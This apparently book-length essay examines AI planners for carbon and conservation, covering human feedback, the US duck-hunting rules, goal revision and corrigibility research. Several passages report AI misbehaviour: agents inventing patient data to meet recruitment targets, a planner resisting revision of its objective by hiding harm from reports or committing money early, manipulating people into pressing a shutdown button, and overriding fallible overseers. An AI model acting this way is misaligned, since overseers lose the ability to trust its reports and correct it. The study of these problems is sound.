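In the peat example, a planner that doesn't ask people first gets its best average result, 3 tonnes per hectare, by draining the bog. If it asks, there is an 80 per cent chance that it drains the bog with approval and gains 9 tonnes, and a 20 per cent chance that it leaves the bog alone and gains nothing. Asking therefore raises the average by 4.2 tonnes, to 7.2. When there is nobody left to ask, the best strategy in this game is to drain the bog, because that gives the best average result. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning thus gives less protection than worst-case planning when people cannot be reached.

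People may also teach by doing something slightly different from what they would do alone. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples would earn her 1.02, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses only 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In a navigation test with 500 random sets of preferences, the robot learned simulated people's preferences better when they taught in this way than when they just pursued their own reward.

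A robot can also mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that takes behaviour literally does better with a person who is teaching than a robot that expects teaching does with a person who is behaving normally. A planner that treated every farming decision as a lesson might conclude that farmers do not care about an unfenced bog, when they could not afford the fence.

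Uncertainty about the objective can also give a system a reason to accept being switched off. But the game has only one human player, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing objectives to future research.

### Human feedback in CAPTAIN

CAPTAIN, the conservation planner trained on simulated landscapes, may become a practical test of learning from local people. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes training it with a method that developers also use for chatbots. People judge the system's outputs, and the system learns a reward from their judgements.

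CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Indigenous peoples, local communities, landowners and others affected would then respond through workshops, surveys or citizens' juries. The software would add their views to the reward and plan again, and the cycle could continue until the result was acceptable. In outline, the new reward is

total reward = standard reward + α × reward from human feedback

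where α sets how much local preferences count against the existing goals for wildlife and cost.

Silvestro and colleagues describe three ways to turn people's views into numbers. People can compare two plans, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate a score for each. If one plan scores 1 point above another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is about 73 per cent. People can also mark places such as hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, which the software turns into areas of extra reward or penalty. For written or spoken comments, a language model would convert the text into numbers that represent its meaning. A community could check a sacred site marked on a map fairly easily, but would find it much harder to verify how the software had represented an hour's discussion.

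Silvestro and colleagues have published a design for the system but no trial of it. No community has used it to change a plan, and there are no maps from before and after feedback to compare, so nobody yet knows how much habitat, carbon or farmland the process would gain or lose.

In *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs*, Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli want to test the software with language models playing officials and residents before approaching communities. The tests would show which kinds of feedback the software handles well, how much feedback it needs before a plan changes, and what it does with contradictory answers. In the November 2025 version, they also hoped that simulated residents could identify conflicts with a community's stated priorities. The revision drops that use and limits the simulation to engineering checks. Commercial language models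 are trained on texts that contain little Indigenous knowledge, which the revision rightly gives as a reason for caution.

People's answers also depend on what else they are offered. Silvestro and colleagues expect that communities asked to accept limits on hunting will want something in return, such as a share of tourism income or stronger property rights. A herder who rejects a plan may object to the land use or to the lack of compensation, and asking the herder to choose between two maps won't show which.

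### When people disagree

The 2026 revision also deals with disagreement. If the software simply pools all the feedback, the people with the most time, confidence or internet access will have the most influence, a problem known as elite capture. Giving more weight to marginalised groups may help, but a weighted average can still favour a plan that is very bad for one of them. Silvestro and colleagues therefore propose learning a separate reward for each group and choosing the plan that does the most for whichever group it serves worst.

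The 1,000-hectare district shows how much this choice matters. Suppose herders care only about the share of today's pasture that remains, conservationists only about biodiversity, and carbon buyers only about carbon, with biodiversity and carbon each measured as a percentage of its possible maximum.

| Plan (hectares of grassland, natural forest, plantation) | Herders | Conservationists | Carbon buyers | Average |
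|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation everywhere (0, 0, 1,000) | 0 | 11 | 100 | 37 |
| Natural forest everywhere (0, 1,000, 0) | 0 | 100 | 60 | 53 |
| No change (700, 300, 0) | 100 | 77 | 25 | 67 |
| Best for the worst-served group (386, 254, 360) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Leaving the district as it is gives the highest average score. The rule that helps the group with the lowest score takes 314 hectares from the herders, because the carbon buyers score lowest on these scales. The rule is meant to protect vulnerable people, but a company that wants offsets can score lower than a family that wants to keep its animals. A group could also gain influence by exaggerating its dissatisfaction.

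Someone must first list the groups that count and decide how to measure their satisfaction. A single entry for "herders" may hide a conflict between people who own large herds and people who gather firewood on the same land. A group missing from the list gets no protection. Silvestro and colleagues accept that there may be no plan that satisfies everyone. They suggest that the software could present a set of acceptable plans for people to debate, which seems better than having the software settle the dispute.

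Russell has not solved this problem either. According to a summary of his book *Human Compatible* from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, a machine that served everyone equally might stop helping its owner in order to help people who were worse off, so few customers would buy it. A company that pays for a carbon planner has a similar reason to prefer one that gives most weight to the company's own preferences.

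Wildlife, people not yet born and families who have already left the district cannot give feedback. In Russell's proposal, the machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, so an orchid or a seabird matters only as far as people care about it. CAPTAIN includes threatened species in its standard reward, so their protection does not depend entirely on support from people in a workshop. A high enough α would still let local preferences override that protection, while an α near zero would make the consultation meaningless.

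### Whether language models have solved the problem

A strong objection is that this approach is out of date. Inverse reward design was meant for robots whose only information about people was a list of numbers. A current language model can already infer that someone who asks it to store carbon does not want it to evict herders or drain a bog. This strengthens Brooks's argument that a program clever enough to cause such harm would understand what it was doing.

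Russell's own account gives the objection some support. He told 80,000 Hours in 2020 that books contain a great deal of information about human preferences, from which a machine could build a general picture before learning about a particular person. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text. They can also suggest a wide range of possible objectives, which was the most obvious thing missing from inverse reward design. A designer could ask a model to list what a carbon target leaves out, and it would probably include peat, streams and grazing rights.

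There is also evidence that AI agents can manage a shared resource sensibly. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five language-model agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish they leave double each month, up to 100 tonnes. A prompting method has the agents first work out how their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same resource. Each agent then takes 10 tonnes, which leaves 50 to grow back to 100, although nobody had proposed a shared limit.

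The objection does not apply to planners like CAPTAIN or Yao's Lake Malawi system, which take maps and numbers as input and were not trained on text about herders. It does give good reason to think that language models can recognise what people generally mean. It is less convincing about a particular place, where a model may lack information about who grazes which field or what they would accept in exchange. A system that recognises what people mean also may not act on it.

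### Knowing the intention and acting on it

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when an honest result would miss a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent is told to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial and to recruit only people who meet the medical criteria. Only 30 patients qualify, and another 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5 when the limit is 10. MiniMax-M2.7 called these results probable data entry errors and replaced all 25 with invented values. An agent that had to find 50 healthy forest plots could falsify field records in a similar way.

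The benchmark, since updated with models from 2026, covers 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8 per cent of its runs. Nine of the 12 models did so in at least a quarter of their runs. Most of them still cheated often when the instructions described a good result without demanding it. Li and colleagues also found many cases in which a model later judged its own actions to be unethical. Ignorance of the rules cannot explain those cases, though a model may recognise a violation more easily afterwards than during a task.

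None of the scenarios concerns the environment, and Li and colleagues built in loopholes on purpose, so the rates do not predict how often agents would cheat in real work. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 also shows that an agent can follow the intended goal under this kind of pressure. But newer versions violated it less often in only five product families and more often in four, so a manager cannot assume that a more knowledgeable model will follow the intended goal more faithfully.

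In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) studied failures that occur without any incentive to cheat. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple 100-step tasks, such as harvesting a renewable resource or keeping two quantities close to a target of 100. The models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity steady, but with two they often began well and then drifted towards increasing one without limit.

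In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within about 10 units of the target for 41 steps. It then repeatedly added to one of them, which finished 227 units too high. In another run, the excess reached almost 11,000. On a task that rewarded balance between two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its effort fairly evenly, but by the eleventh step it was putting everything into one good, and it did so until the end. A hint about the need for balance improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

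Pihlakas and Kuriakose have not established the cause, but they suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, or that training on rewards that simply add objectives together may encourage them to favour one objective. A simple sum has the same effect in the district, where the best plan is often a single land cover. Both models were small and are now old, there were only ten runs of each task, and the published examples are selected failures without overall rates. The study is weak evidence of how often a current agent would drift, but it shows why a short trial is not enough, because a manager who checked that run of GPT-4o mini after 40 steps would have found nothing wrong.

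Sharing a resource makes the task harder because each agent also has to anticipate the others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of language models failed to preserve the resource in GovSim, the 2024 test that includes the fishery, and that stronger reasoning has not reliably led to cooperation in related experiments. The margin for error can be small. If each of the five agents at the lake tried to take 12 tonnes a month instead of 10, the fish would be gone by the third month.

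## Revising the objective when harm is found

A planner that consults people can learn only what they know at the time. Herders might approve a plantation and find five years later that their stream has dried up, so people need a way to change the objective after the system has begun work.

### The model, the plan and the objective

Goal revision means changing the system's objective, rather than its plan or its model, which is its description of how the land responds. If the manager of the 1,000-hectare district learns that plantations there gain 7 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year, not 10, the manager should correct the model. If the nursery runs out of seedlings, the manager should change this year's plan. But if the system forecasts carbon correctly, carries out the best plan for carbon and leaves the herders without pasture, the manager has to change the objective, because improving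 the model or the plan won't help the herders.

Since the 1970s, environmental managers have used adaptive management, a cycle of acting, monitoring and updating. They usually update the model and the plan. "Double-loop learning", a term from organisational theory, adds a slower cycle in which people reconsider the objective, the permitted actions and how they measure success.

Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, compare the formal version of adaptive management with reinforcement learning. Both have states, actions, rewards and a policy. In formal adaptive management, the manager starts with several competing models and a probability for each. After every action, the manager compares the predictions with what happened and applies Bayes' rule:

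new probability of a model ∝ old probability × probability the model gave to the observed result

If two models start out equally likely, and one gave the observed result a 30 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, their probabilities become 75 and 25 per cent. Dynamic programming then calculates the best policy using these updated probabilities. "Model-free" reinforcement learning improves the policy directly from experience, which can come from simulations, historical records or the real world, without searching for the best model. In both cases, more data leads to better decisions for a given reward but does not change the reward itself.

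Chapman and colleagues point out that managers often rely on rules of thumb instead of the formal method. Rules of thumb let them account for politics and local circumstances that the models leave out, but also allow goals to shift without anyone deciding to change them.

One case shows how much a formal model can leave out. For nearly a decade, the US Geological Survey used adaptive management to decide how a hydropower dam should release water into the Tallapoosa River. Monitoring covered both the river's ecology and what people valued about it, so the agency could learn about both. But the calculation included only three possible states of the river and four patterns of flow from the dam. People still disagree about the best way to provide for wildlife and recreation.

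### A theorem about updating an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a fixed, incomplete objective can eventually cause unlimited harm. They also studied what happens if a person can revise the objective. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. Each objective can still include only a fixed number, J, of the things the person cares about.

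Regular reviews alone do not rule out serious harm, because before the first review the robot might destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. A person who wanted protection against the worst case would have to switch the robot off immediately and would gain nothing from it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an "efficient" robot, which reduces an omitted good only to free resources for the goods in its objective. At each review, the person fills the objective with the J goods that have the highest sensitivity, meaning those for which slightly more of the shared resources would benefit the person most. Every small improvement in the objective then moves resources from goods the person currently cares about less to goods the person currently cares about more. As the chosen goods increase, their sensitivity falls, and the person updates the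 list. Each step can be guaranteed to bring an improvement until the J + 1 most sensitive goods are all equally sensitive.

The guarantee holds only close to the state in which the person chose the objective, so the robot must not change the world too much between reviews. In the invented formula for what the district's people value, the total peaks at about 3.09, after 250 hectares of planting. Suppose the manager lets planting continue as long as each review shows a higher value than the last. If the system plants 50 hectares between reviews, the manager sees the first decline at 300 hectares and stops with the value at 3.08. If it plants 350 hectares between reviews, the value at the first review is 3.07, which looks like a success, so planting continues. By the second review, the grassland has gone and the value is 2.58.

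The person must also know how sensitive every good is, including those outside the objective, which in practice requires monitoring them all. The theorem doesn't establish how large the total improvement will be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches the best possible state if the robot can also hold every omitted good constant and each new objective contains the most and least sensitive goods. They acknowledge that both kinds of robot would be hard to build. Their model also leaves out irreversible changes, whereas a real district may be unable to recover an old forest or bring back families who have left.

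### How the United States sets duck-hunting rules

Every year, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service publishes the objective and models behind its duck-hunting rules, along with the resulting plan, so outsiders can see how it has revised them. Dynamic programming produces the plan, and officials make the final decision.

The country has four flyways, administrative regions that follow the birds' migration routes. In the Mississippi and Central flyways, the rules depend on the number of mallards breeding in the middle of the continent and the number of ponds on the prairies, where many ducks raise their young. The agency can close the season or choose restrictive, moderate or liberal rules. In the Mississippi Flyway, a restrictive season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day, and a liberal one lasts 60 days with a limit of six. The agency expects hunters to kill about 5.5 per cent of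 adult male mallards in a restrictive season and 11 per cent in a liberal one.

Until the 2022 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service weighed four population models. They differed on whether hunting adds to natural deaths or partly replaces them, and on how strongly crowding reduces breeding. According to the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2022 Hunting Season* (2021), the evidence by then gave 72 per cent of the weight to models in which hunting adds to natural deaths and over 99 per cent to those with a weak crowding effect.

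The objective at that time was to maximise the total harvest over the long term, but each duck shot counted for less if the agency expected the population to fall below 8.5 million. The discount grew with the expected shortfall. Most of that figure came from the North American Waterfowl Management Plan, a continental conservation plan. The resulting rules were more cautious than those for maximising harvest alone, but allowed more hunting than a strategy that aimed only for the population goal.

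### Changes to the limit on closed seasons

The agency also limits when the optimiser may close the season. In 2003, at the request of the flyway councils, it ruled out closures whenever there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. It reasoned that closures above that level did not seem necessary for a sustainable harvest, and that keeping the season open appeared to have a negligible effect on other ducks in the region.

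In 2008, the agency stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of the mid-continent population, so it had to lower the limit. Subtracting the Alaskan birds counted in 1985 gave 5.25 million, but that limit produced 70 per cent more closed seasons in simulations. The agency chose 4.75 million instead, partly because the Alaskan population had grown since 1985. With the lower limit, the expected results were equivalent to those before the change.

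That was a reasonable way to keep a change in definitions from accidentally changing the rules. But a manager who dislikes closures could use the same method to loosen any limit, by adjusting it until the simulations produce the desired number. The published reasoning helps outsiders tell whether a limit was adjusted to preserve the rules or to loosen them.

### From one species to four in the Atlantic region

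The Atlantic Flyway used to set its general duck season by the number of eastern mallards alone. In 2018, it switched to green-winged teal, wood ducks, ring-necked ducks and goldeneyes. The flyway's representatives say in the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* that this mix better reflects the habitats and birds available to its hunters.

The objective for the four species is 98 per cent of the maximum long-term harvest. In the basic growth model, which the agency adapts for these species, harvesting 2 per cent less than the maximum makes the population of a single species 14 per cent larger, because it stays at about 57 per cent of the level its habitat can support instead of 50 per cent.

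The switch left mallards out of the calculation for the general season. Boomer, a biologist at the agency, describes a separate strategy for eastern mallards that came into use with the 2023–24 season. It sets how many mallards a hunter may take each day, while the four-species system still sets the length of the mallard season.

The flyway also planned what its representatives called a "double loop", in which it would revise the weight given to each of the four species. According to the Harvest Management Working Group's *2022 Annual Meeting Report*, these weights depend on how important each species is to hunters in three parts of the flyway and on how many days people spend hunting there. Both measures concern hunters, so the revised weights could fail to reflect a loss that matters to other people. The representatives postponed the revision until after the 2023–24 season to have enough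 data.

### The end of the 8.5 million goal

By January 2023, the objective for mid-continent mallards no longer included a population goal. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Hunting; Proposed 2023-24 Frameworks for Migratory Bird Hunting Regulations* (2023) gives the objective as the maximum long-term sustainable harvest, as does the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2024 Hunting Season* (2023).

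The next table compares the agency's published plans for the 2022 and 2024 seasons. Both assume a liberal season the year before.

| Mid-continent mallards (millions) | Plan for 2022 | Plan for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Closed | Restrictive, moderate or liberal, depending on ponds |
| 5.5 | Restrictive | Moderate or liberal, depending on ponds |
| 6.25 | Restrictive | Liberal |
| 7 | Restrictive, moderate or liberal, depending on ponds | Liberal |
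| 8.5 | Liberal | Liberal |

The new plan lowered the smallest mallard population that guarantees a liberal season, regardless of the number of ponds, from 8.5 million to 5.75 million. Surveyors counted 6.22 million mallards in 2023, the lowest count since the series began in 1992. The new plan prescribed a liberal season, whereas the old one would have prescribed a restrictive season at that population for any number of ponds in its table.

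The limit on closures also lost its effect. In the 2022 plan, the season is always closed at 4.5 million mallards and always open at 4.75 million, which suggests that the limit was preventing closures the optimiser would otherwise have chosen. In the 2024 plan, the optimiser chooses no closures above 4.25 million.

The agency changed its population model at the same time, replacing four competing models with a single "integrated" one, so it would be wrong to attribute all of this to the missing goal. In Outdoor Life's *Good News for Duck Hunters*, Pat Devers of the Fish and Wildlife Service compared the method, used in a similar model for eastern mallards, to a tug of war. If the counts suggest rapid growth but the data on survival and breeding do not, the model produces the estimate that best fits all of them. The older plan also counts ponds only in the Canadian prairies, while the newer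 one includes the United States.

The new model seems to have made a real difference. The agency predicted an average of 7.14 million mallards under the 2022 plan and 7.74 million under the 2024 plan. Removing a penalty for low populations would not normally raise the average, so the new model probably predicts that the prairies can produce more ducks under hunting. Removing the goal must still have loosened the rules somewhat, because the agency described the old objective as more cautious than maximising harvest alone. Measuring how much would require running the new model with the old goal.

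The proposed rules of January 2023 state the new objective without giving a reason for it. The 2024 report's section on objectives does not mention the old goal, though it explains the changes of 2003 and 2008 at length. In a hunting forum post, *Change To Federal Mallard Pop Goal and Impact on Seasons*, Patterson compared the two plans and asked why the goal was gone. One reply, from someone who claimed to sit on New Jersey's migratory bird council, gave an unofficial explanation that may be partly right. It cited falling numbers of hunters and a growing belief that hunting has little effect on duck populations.

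The old objective gave a reason to keep more mallards than hunting requires, and the new one does not. Revising a goal can therefore loosen protection as well as tighten it, including when the population is unusually low. None of this proves that mallards are in danger. Maximising the long-term harvest requires a lasting population, and the agency had already noted that some closures in the older plan reflected the 8.5 million goal and were not necessary to protect the birds.

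An agency could make revisions easier to judge by changing the model and the objective one at a time and publishing the resulting plan after each change. It could also require the same evidence and consultation to loosen a limit as to tighten one.

### Monitoring what the objective leaves out

A revision process has to begin with information about things outside the objective. In the district, that would include the area of pasture, the flow of streams and the number of grassland birds. No list will be complete, so herders also need a way to report harm that nobody chose to measure.

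A total can hide a loss even when people monitor the right thing. Mallards are increasing in eastern Canada and declining in the north-eastern United States, but the eastern mallard strategy sets hunting limits based on their combined number. The strategy has no constraint to protect the American birds, and the Atlantic Flyway's representatives warn in the Harvest Management Working Group's 2023 report that hunting limits could stay liberal while those birds continue to decline.

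Monitoring also needs money every year, including years when it finds nothing wrong. The agency's bird programme had received flat budgets for over a decade, and the Harvest Management Working Group discussed ways to halve monitoring costs. The flyway councils objected that this would make the population estimates less certain and might force stricter rules.

The pandemic stopped the main survey in 2020 and 2021, so the agency based the rules for the 2022 season on a predicted population of 8.62 million mid-continent mallards. Many biologists in the Mississippi Flyway thought the predictions were unrealistic because the prairies were in drought, and they questioned the liberal season that followed. Without a survey, the agency had no direct count to settle the argument.

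### Triggers and authority

People should agree in advance on which result will trigger a review. Otherwise, anyone who benefits from the current plan can argue for another year of data.

The duck rules have lacked such a trigger. Under a process the agency adopted in 2013, officials choose the rules in the autumn, before the following spring's survey. The agency said it would work with the flyway councils to define the "extreme situations" that would justify changing the rules after the survey. In December 2023, the Mississippi Flyway complained for the third year running that this work had never begun. The agency had also indicated informally that it would consider only a complete closure in such a case.

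A trigger that is too sensitive will cause false alarms. Suppose stream flow in the district falls below a warning level by chance in one year out of ten, and one year's flow does not affect the next. If a single low year starts a review, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. Requiring two low years in a row reduces this to about 8 per cent, but delays the response to a real decline by a year. If the harm would be irreversible, it may be better to accept the false alarms than the delay.

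Once the trigger occurs, someone must have the authority to change the objective. In December 2020, the Harvest Management Working Group prioritized a broad reconsideration of duck management. It surveyed managers and drafted a problem statement. In March 2022, the Pacific Flyway objected that the work was unwarranted and outside the group's remit. Its representatives promised comments on the draft by 20 May but did not send them, and the work stalled. The Mississippi Flyway considers all four flyways' agreement essential to any national strategy, so one reluctant flyway can hold up the others. The agency still dropped the 8.5 million goal from its yearly calculation while the wider review was stalled.

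In the district, the funder should not be the only party with the power to revise the target, since it pays for carbon and may not notice the loss of pasture. The herders could have the right to suspend planting until a review is complete, even if they can't choose the new objective.

### Recalculating and checking the plan

After a revision, the system has to recalculate the whole plan, because removing only the most harmful part can leave land or money in the wrong place. Dynamic programming can do this quickly for a small problem, but a reinforcement learning system usually needs more training because it learned its policy from the old reward. If it learns from historical records, those records may contain few examples of what the new objective requires. Chapman and colleagues identify estimating the results of untried policies as a key challenge for environmental uses.

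Revising an objective can also introduce a new error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate step or go on to its final goal. Reaching the goal earns a very large reward, followed by a long period with almost none. If the designer also rewards the intermediate step slightly, the agent can earn more on average by staying there forever. A manager worried about slow planting might add a small reward for growing seedlings, and the system might then keep filling the nursery without planting the trees.

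The people who set the new priorities should therefore see the resulting plan before they approve it. During a revision of the rules for pintails, another species of duck, states in the Mississippi Flyway took part in an exercise that ranked possible strategies by what the states said they valued. For most states, the strategy with the fewest closed seasons came first. Such strategies would keep hunting open until the population fell to about 1 million, below both the lowest count on record (1.78 million) and the sustainable level estimated with the agency's model (about 1.5 million). According to the Harvest Management Working Group's 2023 report, the flyway's specialists had serious reservations once they considered what their ranking implied.

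An existing limit may also need to change because its effects have changed. The United States and Canada agreed to share the harvest of black ducks equally, and their software penalised any plan in which one country would take more than 60 per cent. The penalty was meant to keep the division fair, but Canadian hunters lost interest and began to take fewer ducks, so it made the American rules stricter even when Canada already had its most liberal rules. The two countries have since loosened the limit, and now apply the penalty only when the best plan for Canada is moderate or restrictive.

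### The district with land for herders

In the 1,000-hectare district, the manager has adopted the 8,000-tonne plan with a biodiversity floor of 500 points, which leaves no grassland. The herders object, and the manager agrees that they need at least 200 hectares of grazing. The revised problem is to

maximise 10p + 6f + g, subject to 0.1p + 0.9f + 0.6g ≥ 500 and g ≥ 200

where p, f and g are again the hectares of plantation, natural forest and grassland. Grassland gains the least carbon, so the system keeps exactly 200 hectares of it. The remaining 800 hectares must supply 380 biodiversity points, because the grassland supplies 120. This requires 425 hectares of plantation and 375 of natural forest.

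| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Plantation (hectares) | 500 | 425 |
| Natural forest (hectares) | 500 | 375 |
| Grassland (hectares) | 0 | 200 |
| Carbon gain (tonnes a year) | 8,000 | 6,700 |
| Biodiversity points | 500 | 500 |

The grazing requirement reduces the carbon gain by 1,300 tonnes a year, or 6.5 tonnes per hectare of pasture. The funder and the herders can now discuss whether the pasture is worth that much carbon. The revision also takes 125 hectares from the natural forest, although nobody had complained about the forest. Because the biodiversity floor counts only the total, anyone who cares about forest species should check the new plan too.

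All this assumes that the manager revises the objective before planting begins. If the system has already carried out the first plan and nobody can turn the trees back into pasture, no grassland is left to meet the new requirement. The herders will have nowhere to graze their animals even if the manager changes the objective.

### Carrying out a plan in stages

Rolling out the plan in stages keeps some of these choices available. Suppose the manager divides the original plan into five yearly stages, each converting 100 hectares of grassland into plantation and 40 into natural forest. For each stage, the next table gives the best plan still available if the herders' needs become known after that stage and nobody can undo the planting.

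| Stages completed | Grassland left (hectares) | Best carbon gain with 200 hectares of grazing (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 6,700 |
| 1 | 560 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 420 | 6,680 |
| 3 | 280 | 6,520 |
| 4 | 140 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0 | Impossible |

For the first three stages, a late discovery means losing at most 180 tonnes a year. The fourth stage makes the requirement impossible to meet, so the manager should check most carefully before that stage, even if the earlier stages went well.

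Carrying out the plan in stages would gain 11,000 fewer tonnes of carbon over five years than carrying it all out in the first year, and the district gives up that carbon even if no harm appears. The manager can reduce this loss by moving quickly on reversible work, or on work that would be useful under several possible objectives. In this example, the first 425 hectares of plantation and the first 75 hectares of new forest are in both the original and the revised plans.

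The stages must also be long enough for harm to appear. A year may be enough to learn that a family has run out of pasture, but streams can go on losing water for decades after people plant trees. Waiting 25 years between stages would be impractical, so the manager could plant one small catchment first, compare its stream with one in a similar unplanted catchment, and leave the land above the herders' main water supply until last.

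## Keeping the objective open to revision

Planting in stages leaves land for a revised plan, but the revision might still not happen. A capable system may have a reason to prevent it, and people may stop asking for it or be unable to afford it.

### Why a system might protect its objective

In the 1,000-hectare district, the original plan gains 8,000 tonnes of carbon a year. The revised plan, which keeps 200 hectares for grazing, gains 6,700. People now prefer the revised plan, but by the original objective it is 1,300 tonnes a year worse. A system that still maximises the original objective would therefore score higher on that objective by preventing the revision, as long as doing so reduced the carbon gain by less than 1,300 tonnes a year.

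*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a system's incentive to resist changes to its objective remains even if the system understands what its designers meant, because it judges the change by its current objective.

The incentive matters only if the system can act on it. The duck-hunting program and CAPTAIN cannot, but an AI agent that writes monitoring reports and places orders might be able to. It could leave a dried-up stream out of a report, or buy seedlings early so that cancelling the planting would waste money.

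The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usual case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, so staying in operation could help with one goal and conflict with another. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. His objection applies less to a planner whose only goal is measured in tonnes of carbon.

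### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has a reason to let people stop it. In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the plan would be for her.

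Suppose a planner proposes to cover a valley with trees. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this is worth +10 to people and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20, because it would dry up their water supply. Its options are worth

acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

stopping: 0

deferring to a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth the most because the person allows the good plan and blocks the bad one. If she makes the wrong decision one time in five, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than stopping. Stopping becomes the better choice only if she is wrong more than three times in seven.

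Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always judges correctly. It does strictly better if it thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly. The argument for deferring weakens as the robot becomes more confident about how the plan will turn out.

| Estimated chance that the plan is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a person who is always right | Deferring to a person who is wrong one time in five |
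|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

When the planner is 90 per cent confident, it does slightly better by ignoring the fallible person. At 100 per cent, any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to ignore her. This can be the right behaviour when the overseer is a poor judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the planner's confidence may be mistaken, and then the person loses control just when her correction is needed.

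The researchers assume that people make random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Someone overseeing land may instead make the same mistake every time. For example, if a funder with no information about streams approves every planting plan, asking for approval is worth −2, the same as acting without it.

Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because a system too unsure of what people want is of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the system can choose from, and a land planner may have thousands. They also assume that asking people doesn't reduce the payoff. If consulting the valley's residents reduced it by 4, deferring to the fallible person would be worth −0.8 and the planner would do better to stop.

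A machine may also have information that its overseer lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that helps a person delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the older or the newer of two operating systems, and only the AI knows which one the deletion code suits. If the AI always asks first, the average result is worth 1. If it asks only when the code is for the newer system, because that code could crash her computer, and otherwise runs the code without asking, the average is 1.75. Under the best strategy for both of them, the AI therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she reasons perfectly.

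A planner with satellite data the manager has never seen could be in a similar position. If the manager knew everything the planner knew, the planner could always defer to the manager without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that giving a person only some extra information can make the AI defer less often.

Soares and colleagues raised a deeper problem before the game was published. A system can be uncertain about what people want but have a completely fixed way of finding out. Suppose a designer defines the true objective as whatever registered landowners prefer. The system will ask the landowners many questions and change its plans in response. But if the manager later wants it to consider the preferences of herders who have no legal title, the system will treat the herders' objections as irrelevant, and it will have the same reason as before to prevent the change.

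### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must tolerate people's efforts to alter it or switch it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety mechanisms, or at least report them, and make sure that any systems it creates can also be corrected.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small part of the problem of keeping an objective open to revision, namely how to make a system shut down when someone presses a button. An obvious method, rewarding the system for shutting down, can give it a reason to interfere with the button's use. If the reward is too low, the system gains by preventing people from pressing the button. If the reward is too high, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

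A more precise method, called utility indifference, sets the compensation so that the system expects the same total either way:

compensation = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down

If the district's planner expects 8,000 tonnes from continuing and nothing from stopping, it receives 8,000 tonnes of credit as compensation when someone presses the shutdown button. It then gains nothing by preventing anyone from pressing it. But because shutdown no longer lowers its score, it has no reason to use even trivial resources to make sure that its planting machines stop too.

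The second problem is that the planner can exploit how the formula calculates compensation. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss, but the weather can serve the same purpose. Suppose a wet year is worth 10 to the planner and a drought is worth 0, with equal chances, so it expects 5. If it arranges for a drought to trigger its own shutdown, the button stays unpressed only in wet years. The expected value if nobody presses the button then rises to 10, and the planner receives that amount as compensation in a drought. It therefore has a reason to make people shut it down whenever conditions are bad.

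Even the meaning of "shut down" can be unclear. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system that is halfway through constructing a building should abandon its machinery at once or first make the site safe. The same question applies to a system that runs drainage pumps above a village, because stopping the pumps could flood people's homes.

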